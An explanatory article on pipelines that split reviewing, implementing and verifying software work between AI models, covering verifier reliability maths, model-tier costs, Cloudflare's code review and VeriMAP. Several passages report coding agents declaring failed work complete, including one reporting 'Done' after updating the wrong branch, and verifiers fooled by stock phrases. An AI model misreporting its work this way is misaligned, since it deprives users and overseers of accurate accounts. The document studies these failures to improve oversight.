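# Pipelines that split review, implementation and verification between AI models, and how to check the verifier

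## The three roles and what a verdict is worth

Some software systems pass a task through several AI models in turn. A reviewer looks for faults in a plan or in existing work and writes down the criteria a good result must meet. An implementer makes the change, and a verifier decides whether it works. All three are usually large language models, and a developer may pick a different model for each role, often a cheaper one for easier work. Most of what researchers know about these pipelines comes from programming and mathematics, where they can check the verifier's decision against a test run, a proof or an expert's grade.

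The *evaluator* reviews a plan or existing work as an adversary would and lists its faults. It also sets the *acceptance criteria*, the conditions a result must meet, before anyone has seen the result. The *implementer* makes the change or produces the answer. The *verifier*, which can be a model or an ordinary program, checks the result against each criterion and gives a *verdict* of pass, fail or "could not check".

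### A date-parsing bug

Suppose a company's invoicing program reads dates from uploaded files. A user in London reports that an invoice dated 03/04/2026 shows up as 4 March when it should be 3 April. The program has a setting for day-first dates, but the function that parses dates ignores it.

The evaluator receives the bug report, the code and the existing tests. It edits nothing. Reading the function for ways it could go wrong, it finds more than the user reported. The function always tries the month first and swaps the numbers only when the first one exceeds 12, so 25/04/2026 comes out right and hides the bug for much of every month. It also turns 31/02/2026, which is no date at all, into 3 March. The evaluator hands on this list of faults together with five criteria:

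1. With the day-first setting, 03/04/2026 gives 3 April 2026.
2. With the month-first setting, 03/04/2026 still gives 4 March 2026.
3. With the day-first setting, 31/02/2026 produces an error.
4. 2026-04-03 gives 3 April 2026 under both settings.
5. All existing tests pass, and nobody has edited them.

The implementer receives the report, the faults, the criteria and the code, then edits the function and passes on the changed files. The verifier receives the report, the criteria, the changed files and a place to run them. It tries the function on each date, runs the old tests, compares the test files with the originals, and returns a verdict on each criterion with the output that supports it. If the new function applies the setting but still rolls 31 February over into March, criterion 3 fails, the other four pass, and the change goes back to the implementer with the failing input.

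### Other names for the same jobs

Developers have not settled on names for the roles, and the same word can refer to roles at opposite ends of the pipeline. Anthropic describes a coding system with a planner, a generator and an evaluator, where "evaluator" mostly means the final checker. VeriMAP, the system in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has a planner that writes the criteria, plus an executor, a verifier and a coordinator. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), a "plan verifier" works before the executor starts. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) includes a "Critical Reviewer" instructed to refute other agents' reasoning and offer no solutions of its own. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the coding model the agent and its separate checker the critic.

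| Name in the source | Source | Role here |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Anthropic | Part of the evaluator's job: turns a short request into a specification |
| Generator | Anthropic | Implementer |
| Evaluator | Anthropic | Verifier; also evaluator when it reviews proposed criteria before coding starts |
| Planner | Xu and colleagues | Evaluator, for the criteria; also splits up the task |
| Executor | Xu and colleagues | Implementer |
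| Verifier | Xu and colleagues | Verifier |
| Coordinator | Xu and colleagues | None of the three: orders the steps and handles retries |
| Plan verifier | *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* | Evaluator |
| Critical Reviewer | *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* | Evaluator |
| Critic | Zhang and colleagues | Verifier that also reports faults for repair |

### Why one model should not do all three

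A capable model could find the date bug, fix it and declare it fixed. Many coding agents, models that edit files and run commands on their own, work this way, but their declarations say little about whether the fix worked. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested agents that had to keep building on their own code. The agents reported a step as complete, without mentioning any shortcoming, in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of the steps that failed.

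Part of the explanation is that agents tend to stop once their own tests pass, and those tests encode their own reading of the request. An implementer that reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March under every setting will write a test that expects 4 March, and the test will pass. In one run from *Multi-step SWE*, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 built a page-layout engine that passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests covered that feature only twice, compared with 22 times in the hidden tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a failure that no test of the code could have caught. The agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but the pull request it was meant to update tracked a different branch.

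There is also evidence that models are biased when they rate their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the correctness of code patches from 0 to 10 and checked the ratings against tests. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one (0.5 is chance). The score was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model had written it in its previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same turn. Telling a model that it was the author did not by itself produce the bias.

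A model can still favour its own wrong answers when it checks them in a new conversation. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six fairly small vision models to check answers to questions about medical images, each time in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. In a further test, the researchers hid who had written each answer. After they adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had written it.

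Researchers disagree about how much of this is a preference for one's own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known experiments on self-preference and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the judge's uncertainty about hard cases. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found weak or no self-preference when four models revised drafts against instructions that a program can check. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts, and found no significant difference between one review in a fresh session and one in the session that had produced the work. Both kinds of review caught a little over a quarter of the errors. Self-preference therefore looks like a weak reason for splitting the roles. The shared misreading is a stronger reason, because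 an author who has misunderstood the request will check the work against the same misunderstanding, even without any bias.

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing 17 ways of organizing checks across seven coding models. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, making the agent recheck its own work before finishing raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the design. Adding a separate critic raised it by 5.9 to 9.5 points. The critic designs cost 1.13 to 1.25 times as much as running without added checks, compared with 1.60 to 1.76 times for designs that reject the agent's first attempt to finish. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real issues from open-source projects, the ranges overlap. Self-checking results ran from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 6.2, while the critic produced gains of 3.9 to 6.6. The critic was always a different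 model from the coder, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the fresh context and how much from the change of model.

The date fix is correct only if it meets all five criteria. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states that when every part must be right and errors are independent, the reliability of the whole is the product of the reliabilities of the parts. An implementer with a 95% chance of meeting each criterion therefore meets all five about 77% of the time. A reviewer needs only one counterexample to reject the change, such as 31/02/2026.

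This advantage is one-sided, because a single fault is enough to reject a fix but finding none doesn't show that the fix is correct. A verifier that tried only the first criterion would have passed the broken fix. The advantage also depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles. Checking a completed Sudoku is far easier than completing it, but checking an answer to a question of factual recall takes the same knowledge as answering it. Checking can also fail badly, as it did with the medical images. When Jin and colleagues had a model solve questions it had answered wrongly again, without seeing its earlier answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. The date bug is a favourable case, because running a function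 on a few strings is easier than writing it.

### How much to trust a pass

Suppose the verifier passes a revised date fix. How likely is it that the fix is correct?

Answering that requires *ground truth*, the best available information about whether the result is correct. It must come from a source other than the verdict being tested. For the date fix, it could be tests that the maintainers wrote and none of the models has seen. Ground truth can itself be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, cites a count that found faulty reference solutions in 11% of HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark.

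If the ground truth is known, three numbers determine what a verdict is worth. The *true accept rate*, *s*, is the share of correct results that the verifier accepts. The *false accept rate*, *f*, is the share of wrong results that it accepts. The *base rate*, *p*, is the share of results that are correct before any verification. A false accept rate of 10% means that the verifier accepts one in ten wrong results, not that one in ten accepted results is wrong.

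Now take *N* results. *Np* of them are correct, and the verifier accepts *Nps* of those. The other *N*(1 − *p*) are wrong, and it accepts *N*(1 − *p*)*f* of those. Divide the correct acceptances by all acceptances, and *N* cancels:

share of accepted work that is correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Statisticians call this share precision. Here is a verifier with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10, checking 2,000 changes at four different base rates:

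| Base rate *p* | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,805 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.50 | 950 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.22 | 418 | 156 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 95 | 190 | 33% |

The verifier is the same in every row, but the share of its acceptances that are mistakes rises from one in ten at a base rate of one half to two in three at a base rate of one in twenty. The value of a verdict therefore depends on the work under review as much as on the verifier. The 0.22 row is realistic, because *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) measured true success rates of 22% to 35% for three leading coding models on its tasks. All three models overestimated their success.

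Aksu derives the same formula from Bayes' rule and also states it in odds, which are easier to calculate mentally. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by *s*/*f*, here 9.5. Even odds become 9.5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 (a base rate of 0.05) become 1 to 2. If *s* equals *f*, the multiplier is 1 and the verdict adds no information, however much correct work the verifier accepts.

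Coding agents that check themselves come close to that. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark where agents extend a program stage by stage, 50.4% of all stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 52.7% of stages where the agent's own final test had passed. The agent's final test passed in 73.8% of stages, so *s* is about 0.77 and *f* is about 0.70, which gives a multiplier of 1.1. The completion reports in *Multi-step SWE* have a slightly higher multiplier, 1.4. At even odds, that makes a reported success about 58% likely to be real.

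A pass can be useful even when it is far from trustworthy. Lu and colleagues define *verifier gain* as the share of accepted work that is correct minus the base rate. For the verifier in the table, the gain is 40 points at a base rate of 0.50, 28 points at 0.05 and only 4 at 0.95, because nearly all the work was already correct. Unlike a pass, a rejection is more reliable when the base rate is low. At a base rate of 0.05, 99.7% of the changes this verifier rejects are wrong, so a rejection is close to conclusive, while a pass is a reason to look again.

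The formula is accurate only if the rates put into it are. When *s* and *f* come from the same verifier checking the same implementer's work, the formula is simple counting. Aksu's version starts from a general rate for the verifier, so it has to assume that, given whether the result is correct, the verifier's errors are independent of the implementer's. The medical-image results violate that assumption, since *f* rose when the checker had made the error itself. A false accept rate measured on one model's mistakes may therefore be too low for another's.

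The base rate also varies, often by more. In *Multi-step SWE*, 43% of steps failed when Claude Opus 5.5 was the implementer and 86% failed when Grok 4.7 was, so *p* was 0.57 and 0.14 respectively. The base rate can also change within a single job. In *FeatureArc*, a passing self-test was right 71.3% of the time when the previous stage had succeeded and 24.5% of the time when it had failed.

When most incoming work is wrong, making the verifier accept less wrong work (lowering *f*) helps far more than making it accept more correct work (raising *s*). At a base rate of 0.05, raising *s* from 0.95 to 1.00 increases the share of accepted work that is correct from 33% to 34%. Halving *f* from 0.10 to 0.05 instead increases it from 33% to 50%.

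## Choosing a model tier for each role

Developers sell models in *tiers*, classes of similar capability and price. *Planner-as-Router* (2026), which describes a system that picks a tier for each part of a task, lists the prices of three Anthropic models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest, costs $1 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that it reads and $5 per million that it writes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs $3 and $15, and Claude Opus 4.7 costs $5 and $25, five times as much as Haiku.

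There are three main ways to divide the tiers. The strongest model can evaluate the work of a cheaper implementer, or it can do the implementation and have cheaper models verify it. The third option is to use models of about the same strength, from different developers, for all the roles.

### Strong evaluator, cheaper implementer

Implementers tend to use the most tokens, because they repeatedly read files, write code and run commands, while an evaluator's output may fit on a page. Using a strong model as the evaluator therefore adds fairly little cost, and it should make the implementer's job easier. For example, once the evaluator has pointed out that a date function turns 31 February into 3 March, a small model may well be able to fix the bug.

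*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) tested this with an expensive "manager" model that directed a cheap "worker" and reviewed its work. On 200 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, the pair solved 62%, compared with 60% for a strong model working alone, and used far fewer of the strong model's tokens. The difference is only four issues, so the results are best read as equal. Adding a manager was worthwhile only when it was a stronger model than the worker. A weak manager with a weak worker solved 42%, slightly less than the weak model alone (44%).

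*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* similarly found that a plan checker was worth its cost only when it could have planned better than the model that wrote the plan. Its best team used GLM-5.1 to write the plan, GPT-5.4 to check it and MiniMax-M2.7 to carry it out. That team scored 83.8% on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require outside tools. The best team without a plan checker used GPT-5.4 to write the plan. It scored 80.4% and cost more, because writing a plan takes more tokens than checking one.

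A cheaper implementer is a bad choice when implementation is the hard part. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) used three tiers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6: Sol (the strongest), Terra and Luna. A lead model could hand planning, implementation or verification to workers, and did the rest itself. The main benchmark, ProgramBench, has 200 tasks. In each one, agents can run a program but can't read its code, and must write a replacement that passes hidden tests.

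When Luna workers wrote code for a Sol lead, the team scored lower than Sol alone and cost more. Luna workers were much more useful as planners that probed the original program and reported how it behaved. A Sol lead with Luna planners achieved 47.5% of the improvement that an all-Sol team made over Sol alone, for 13.9% of the extra cost. With 16 Luna planners, it came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. The lead still had to be strong, since a Terra lead with Luna workers scored 10.3% below Sol alone.

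The difference between the two coding experiments probably comes from the tasks. In SWE-bench Lite, the worker changes an existing program, and the manager can say fairly precisely what the change should do. In ProgramBench, the lead has to fit together pieces of a new program. Samway and colleagues also tried Commit0-Lite, where agents fill in Python libraries from a supplied skeleton. Extra workers helped most with implementation there, but the benchmark has only 16 tasks, and the models were already close to the maximum score.

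Their results also suggest that a cheap model can do part of an evaluator's work, collecting facts and possible faults, if a strong one interprets them. Insert Chaos' *The Prover, The Skeptic, and The Judge*, a blog post about automated security testing, recommends this division. A cheap model looks for vulnerabilities, a stronger one tries to refute each claim, and a judge rules on it. The post's reason is that cheap models report too many vulnerabilities and exaggerate their severity. This is one practitioner's experience, without measurements.

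### Strong implementer, cheaper verifier

The argument for spending the money on the implementer is that if 95% of changes are correct before anyone checks them, even a mediocre verifier lets few bad ones through. Checking a change is also often easier than making it, so a smaller model might be good enough as the verifier.

Strong models make mistakes that are hard to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this with GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered questions as an implementer and checked answers as a verifier. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language.

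Each model answered every question 64 times. The researchers compared the answers with the known solutions and defined a question's difficulty by the models' average success rate. They then gave the verifiers eight answers per question from each model, half of them correct where possible. A verifier received the question and the answer but not the known solution. It wrote out its reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

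**Problem difficulty** mainly affected how well verifiers recognized correct answers. The true accept rate, *s*, rose steadily as questions got easier, while the false accept rate, *f*, showed no clear trend. Verifiers often solved the question themselves and compared the results, so on hard questions they rejected correct answers that differed from their own wrong ones. In the hard group, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind. A pipeline is therefore likely to send back more correct work when its tasks are harder.

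**The implementer's strength** mainly affected how well verifiers recognized wrong answers. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics answers, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones from the small Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or slip on basic arithmetic, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. Verifiers mostly accepted more than 70% of correct answers, and the rate approached 100% for the strongest implementers.

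This example uses invented base rates and assumes the verifier accepts every correct answer. With a weak implementer that is right half the time and *f* at 0.32, verification raises the share of correct work from 50% to 76%. With a strong implementer that is right 90% of the time and *f* at 0.83, the share rises only from 90% to 92%, although the accepted work is still better than the weak implementer's.

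**The verifier's strength** mattered most on questions of medium difficulty, where verification performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions a model could solve. The verification score is the average of *s* and 1 − *f*, so guessing gives 0.5. On hard mathematics problems, the score levelled off at about 0.65 however capable the verifier was. On the easiest ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, yet their verification scores differed by about 0.1, because being able to solve a problem was not enough to spot a subtle mistake in another solution.

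Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. The small model did about as well as GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and on answers from strong implementers. But neither verifier helped much in those cases, with gains of about 10 percentage points at best. Most answers to the easy problems were already right, neither model could judge answers to the hardest ones, and both missed strong implementers' errors.

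A strong verifier helped weaker implementers more than stronger ones. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o cut the gap between Google's Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Across the full sets of problems, verification more often closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong model.

These models are old by 2026 standards, but later work mostly agrees with the findings. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) had three language models rate the explanations that seven others gave for their answers. The most accurate of the seven, which included Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, tended to be among those whose right and wrong answers were hardest for the raters to tell apart. Most of the difference between models came from their wrong answers. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a verifier questioned another model over several rounds. The verifier's decisions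 were useful on graduate-level chemistry and physics questions but close to chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions at the edge of expert knowledge.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) is more encouraging about small verifiers. They accepted flawed proofs an average of 13.3 points more often than the strongest models did, but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Much of the weakness seemed to come from the prompts. With a set of 12 prompts, the open model GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified the errors in all but 3 of 140 flawed proofs. However, the researchers had searched for prompts using those same proofs. The count also leaves out correct proofs, so it doesn't show how often the model would reject them with these prompts.

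A larger verifier isn't necessarily safe either. *Checking the Checkers* cites tests in which the "answer" was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, with no solution. Llama-3-70B accepted such answers 80.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o.

The verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' experiments could only read, but a verifier that can run the date function on 31/02/2026 will see the same output whether it is a small model or a large one. A stronger model may be better at thinking of that date, but the evaluator has already put it in the criteria. A strong evaluator can therefore make a cheap verifier more useful. Cheap verifiers still need a specific task. In Samway and colleagues' experiments, sending Luna workers to test a Sol lead's program left the score essentially unchanged, and adding more than four brought no further improvement.

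### Equal tiers from different developers

Using equally strong models avoids having a verifier too weak to notice another model's sophisticated errors. Choosing models from different developers should also reduce the mistakes they share, and Lu and colleagues found that models were particularly effective at checking answers from other model families. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, teams that used one model for all three roles scored 68% to 73%, compared with 83.8% for the mixed team. The mixed team also put each model in a role that suited it, so the difference isn't due only to using models from different developers.

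On ProgramBench, all-strong teams cost three to seven times as much as a single strong agent. Using models from different developers provides only limited independence, since they still make many of the same mistakes. Two models at the same price may also not be equally good at the same job. Pipeline builders can compare them by copying the design of *TeamBench* (2026), which takes one model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, tries every assignment to planner, executor and verifier, and runs all 27 combinations on the same 25 tasks.

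### Cloudflare's code review

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses several model tiers to review changes to its own software. The models do the evaluator's and verifier's work on merge requests (engineers' proposals to add code to a project). Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system in detail.

A review goes through these steps:

1. The system removes files that would waste the reviewers' attention, such as lists of installed packages and most generated code. It keeps database migrations, which can look generated but change how a program stores its data.
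2. It assigns the request a risk level based on the number of changed lines and files and on whether any of them look security-related.
3. A coordinator model starts up to seven specialist reviewers. They cover code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, Cloudflare's engineering rules and the instructions that the project gives to AI agents.
4. Each specialist works in its own session, reads the relevant changes and can search the rest of the code. It labels each finding critical, a warning or a suggestion. Its prompt also lists things to ignore, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions.
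5. The coordinator merges duplicates, reassesses severity and drops findings that look speculative or wrong. If it is unsure, it reads the source code.
6. The coordinator approves the request, withdraws an earlier approval or blocks the merge. One critical finding is enough to block it, but a single warning still leads to approval with comments.

An engineer can force an approval by commenting "break glass". When an engineer pushes new code, the system reviews the request again with access to its earlier findings.

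The coordinator uses the most expensive models, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4, because it has to judge the other reviewers' findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.3 Codex reviews code quality, security and performance. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, handles lighter reading such as documentation. If a model is overloaded, the system can switch to an older one from the same family, so a different model may review the same request on another day.

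The risk level determines how many of these models run:

| Risk level | Changes covered | Models used | Reviews in 30 days | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines in up to 20 files | Cheaper coordinator and one general reviewer | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines in up to 20 files | Coordinator and three reviewers | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger, or any security-sensitive file | Coordinator and all specialists | 78,611 | $1.68 |

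Cloudflare counted 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests between 10 March and 9 April 2026. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds and cost $0.98, the average cost was $1.19, and 99% cost less than $5. Each merge request averaged 2.7 reviews, which together cost about $3.25. Top-tier models accounted for roughly half the total cost, even though each review used only one coordinator.

All of these figures come from Cloudflare. They leave out the cost of Kimi, which runs on Cloudflare's computing service and which the company counts as free. Another company would have to pay for the 11.7 billion input tokens that Kimi processed.

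More importantly, Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings were wrong or how many faults the reviewers missed. It says engineers used the "break glass" override on only 0.6% of merge requests. That suggests the system seldom got in their way, but it doesn't measure missed bugs, because engineers have no reason to override a reviewer that missed one. Cloudflare also says the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but by its own counts the code quality reviewer's share was 8.6%.

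The company acknowledges that the reviewers often lack information about why engineers designed a system as they did, can't confirm that every program affected by a change has been updated, and struggle with bugs that depend on precise timing. It also says large changes are expensive to review.

Routing by risk also has a weakness, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its consequences. A fix to the invoicing program's date function might change eight lines in a file with nothing security-related in its name. Under Cloudflare's rules, the fix would count as trivial and get one general reviewer, although a mistake could put the wrong date on thousands of invoices.

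A pipeline can also route work by a cheap verifier's confidence. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a cheap model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the score determines whether the system runs a more expensive, stronger check. The more the scores for right and wrong answers overlap, the more often the system needs the stronger check. This approach saves money when the cheap model is unsure about the answers it would otherwise misjudge. It won't help with convincing errors that get high scores, which strong implementers tend to make.

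### Counting reruns and wrong acceptances

Choosing models by token price alone can lead to the wrong arrangement. In this example with invented prices, a large model costs $0.30 to evaluate a task, $1.00 per implementation attempt and $0.40 per verification. A small model costs a fifth as much, the same ratio as between Opus and Haiku, so the same jobs cost $0.06, $0.20 and $0.08.

The evaluator runs once. The implementer and verifier then repeat their work until the verifier accepts a result. Any one attempt has this chance of acceptance:

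*a* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

On average, the pipeline needs 1/*a* attempts. If *E*, *I* and *V* are the costs of evaluation, implementation and verification, and *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong result, then the expected cost of an accepted change is:

*E* + (*I* + *V*)/*a* + *L*(1 − *p*)*f*/*a*

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being correct, whatever happened before. It leaves out the cost of human review. Suppose a wrong acceptance costs $50, and the three arrangements have these equally invented rates:

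| Arrangement | *p* | *s* | *f* | Cost of one pass | Cost with reruns | Accepted work that is wrong | Total with losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small implementer, large evaluator and verifier | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.15 | $0.90 | $1.44 | 14.3% | $8.59 |
| Large implementer, small evaluator and verifier | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | $1.14 | $1.38 | 12.2% | $7.47 |
| Large models in every role, from different developers | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 | $1.70 | $2.01 | 7.3% | $5.67 |

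The small implementer is cheapest for a single pass, but it needs 1.9 attempts on average, compared with 1.2 for the large one. With reruns included, a large implementer with small models in the other roles is slightly cheaper. If a wrong acceptance costs more than about $13, large models in every role are the best value, overtaking the large implementer with a small verifier. The cheaper verifier is therefore the sensible choice for a typo in an internal document, but probably not for the invoice dates.

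These rankings depend on the rates. If clearer criteria raised the small implementer's success rate from 50% to 65%, its total would fall from $8.59 to $5.36, the lowest of the three. That is the best argument for paying for a strong evaluator, and a team can test whether the evaluator's criteria help by running the same tasks with and without them.

The verifier's false accept rate can also change the ranking, in a way that the token bill doesn't show. If the small verifier accepted 83% of the large implementer's errors instead of 50%, the cost with reruns would fall from $1.38 to $1.28 because the pipeline would send less work back, but the total including losses would rise from $7.47 to $10.65.

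## Finding faults and setting acceptance criteria before implementation

The evaluator has to give evidence for each fault it reports, and it has to write acceptance criteria that someone else can check.

A useful fault report gives the place in the code, an input that triggers the fault, the result the program produces and the result it should produce. For the invoicing program, a reviewer might report that with the day-first setting, the date function turns 31/02/2026 into 3 March 2026 when it should reject the date. Anyone with a copy of the program can check that in a minute. A report that the date handling "looks fragile" is too vague for the implementer to act on or the verifier to test.

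### Turning a request into criteria

If the request only says that the program should "handle dates properly", the implementer and the verifier could both accept a function that still gets the London user's invoices wrong. To make the request checkable, the evaluator has to specify inputs, the settings that affect them and the expected results. The first three criteria for the date bug do this by requiring that 03/04/2026 gives 3 April with the day-first setting and 4 March with the month-first setting, and that 31/02/2026 produces an error.

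Running these on the old function before anyone edits it is an easy way to test the criteria themselves. The day-first criterion and the one for 31 February should fail, because they describe the faults. The month-first criterion should pass, because it covers behaviour that already works. If the day-first criterion passes on the old code, either the bug isn't there or the criterion doesn't detect it.

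A precise criterion can still be wrong. Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering*, warn that generated criteria may leave out important constraints or add assumptions that nobody asked for. The date criteria do both. Nobody said whether an impossible date should produce an error, leave the field blank or go to a person for checking, so the evaluator chose to require an error. The criteria also don't cover 25/04/2026 under the month-first setting. The old function swaps the numbers and reads this date as 25 April. An implementer could keep the swap or reject the date and still meet every criterion.

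Whoever owns the program should make these decisions. Abbasi and colleagues built a prototype that shows criteria from up to four models side by side, and a person selects, edits or regenerates them before submitting a final version. The researchers have not yet measured whether this produces better criteria.

*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models turn requirements into tests. The researchers collected 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects, each with a test by the project's developers. An agent had to write a test from each requirement without seeing the code that implemented the behaviour. The researchers then ran the agent's test on the real program and on *mutants*, copies of the program with small deliberate errors. A test counted as adequate if it passed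 on the real program and caught every mutant that the developers' test caught.

The setup with the most passing tests, OpenAI's Codex agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, wrote a passing test for 82.8% of requirements but an adequate one for only 33.8%. Replacing DeepSeek with GPT-6 Sol made the tests 4.9 times as expensive, and the adequate share fell to 31.3%. In 90% to 99% of cases where a test passed but missed mutants, the requirement left the starting conditions ambiguous or the expected result unstated. The evaluator may therefore gain more from asking the user one question than from switching to a stronger model.

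*From What to How* (2026) found that model-written acceptance tests could match human ones in code coverage, which seems to contradict the previous point. But coverage measures which code a test runs, not whether it checks the result. A test that calls the date function on 03/04/2026 and ignores the answer covers the same lines of the function as one that checks for 3 April.

### VeriMAP: writing the checks into the plan

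In Xu and colleagues' VeriMAP system, the planner writes the criteria at the same time as the plan. It splits the task into subtasks and gives each one an instruction, named inputs and outputs, and a set of *verification functions*. Some are short Python programs that test the output. Others are written instructions for a language model, which checks qualities that code can't easily test, such as whether a summary is accurate. The planner has no access to the benchmark's own tests.

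The rest of the process works like this:

1. The coordinator puts the subtasks in order, so that each one starts with the outputs it needs.
2. An executor receives one subtask and its inputs, but not the overall task.
3. The verifier runs every verification function on the output. A single failure fails the subtask.
4. After a failure, the executor gets the error message or explanation and tries again, up to three attempts in total.
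5. If the third attempt fails, the planner receives the failed plan with a record of what went wrong and writes a new one. The system gives up after five rounds.

One of the test problems shows what a specific check can add. It asks for a value of *x* that never solves this equation, whatever the value of *a*:

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0

The executor rearranged the equation to isolate *a*, found that the denominator was zero at 2 and −2, and gave both as answers. A general-purpose verifier accepted this reasoning. The planner's Python check instead substituted each value into the original equation. At −2 everything cancels, so −2 solves the equation for every *a*, the opposite of what the problem asks for. The answer failed the check, and on the next attempt the executor correctly answered 2.

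Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the executor and verifier. They tested the system on five datasets, which cover questions that require facts from several news articles (MultiHopRAG), programming (HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (Olympiads). They compared it with each model working alone with the same tools, with the same kind of plan without a verifier, and with a plan plus a general verifier that judged each output against the subtask's instruction.

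| Correct results (%) | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 61.2 | 81.1 | 27.0 | 90.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Plan, no verifier | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Plan, general verifier | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VeriMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |

VeriMAP scored highest on every dataset, but some of its margins over GPT-4.1 alone are tiny. It solved three more of the 74 test tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard and two more of the 500 problems in Olympiads. Its gain over the general verifier is more convincing, at about 12 points on each of these datasets.

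The choice of planner also matters a lot. With OpenAI's o3 as the planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the Olympiads problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP answered 64.6% of the MultiHopRAG questions, compared with 84.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. Dividing up a task that a strong model can already do may just add opportunities for error.

Much of the gain depended on writing new plans after failures. When the researchers allowed only one plan, VeriMAP's score on BigCodeBench-Hard fell from 40.5% to 31.1%. The system with the general verifier scored 28.4% with or without new plans, probably because its verifier rarely found anything wrong. VeriMAP generally cost about a tenth of a cent more per task than a single agent. The executor was the largest expense. On programming tasks, VeriMAP's verification cost less than the general verifier's because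 running a Python check uses no tokens.

### When a verification function is wrong

If a check is too loose, a wrong result passes to the next subtask. If it is too strict, the executor has to redo correct work, and after three rejections the planner replaces the whole plan. The executor can't easily recognize a bad check because it isn't told the overall task.

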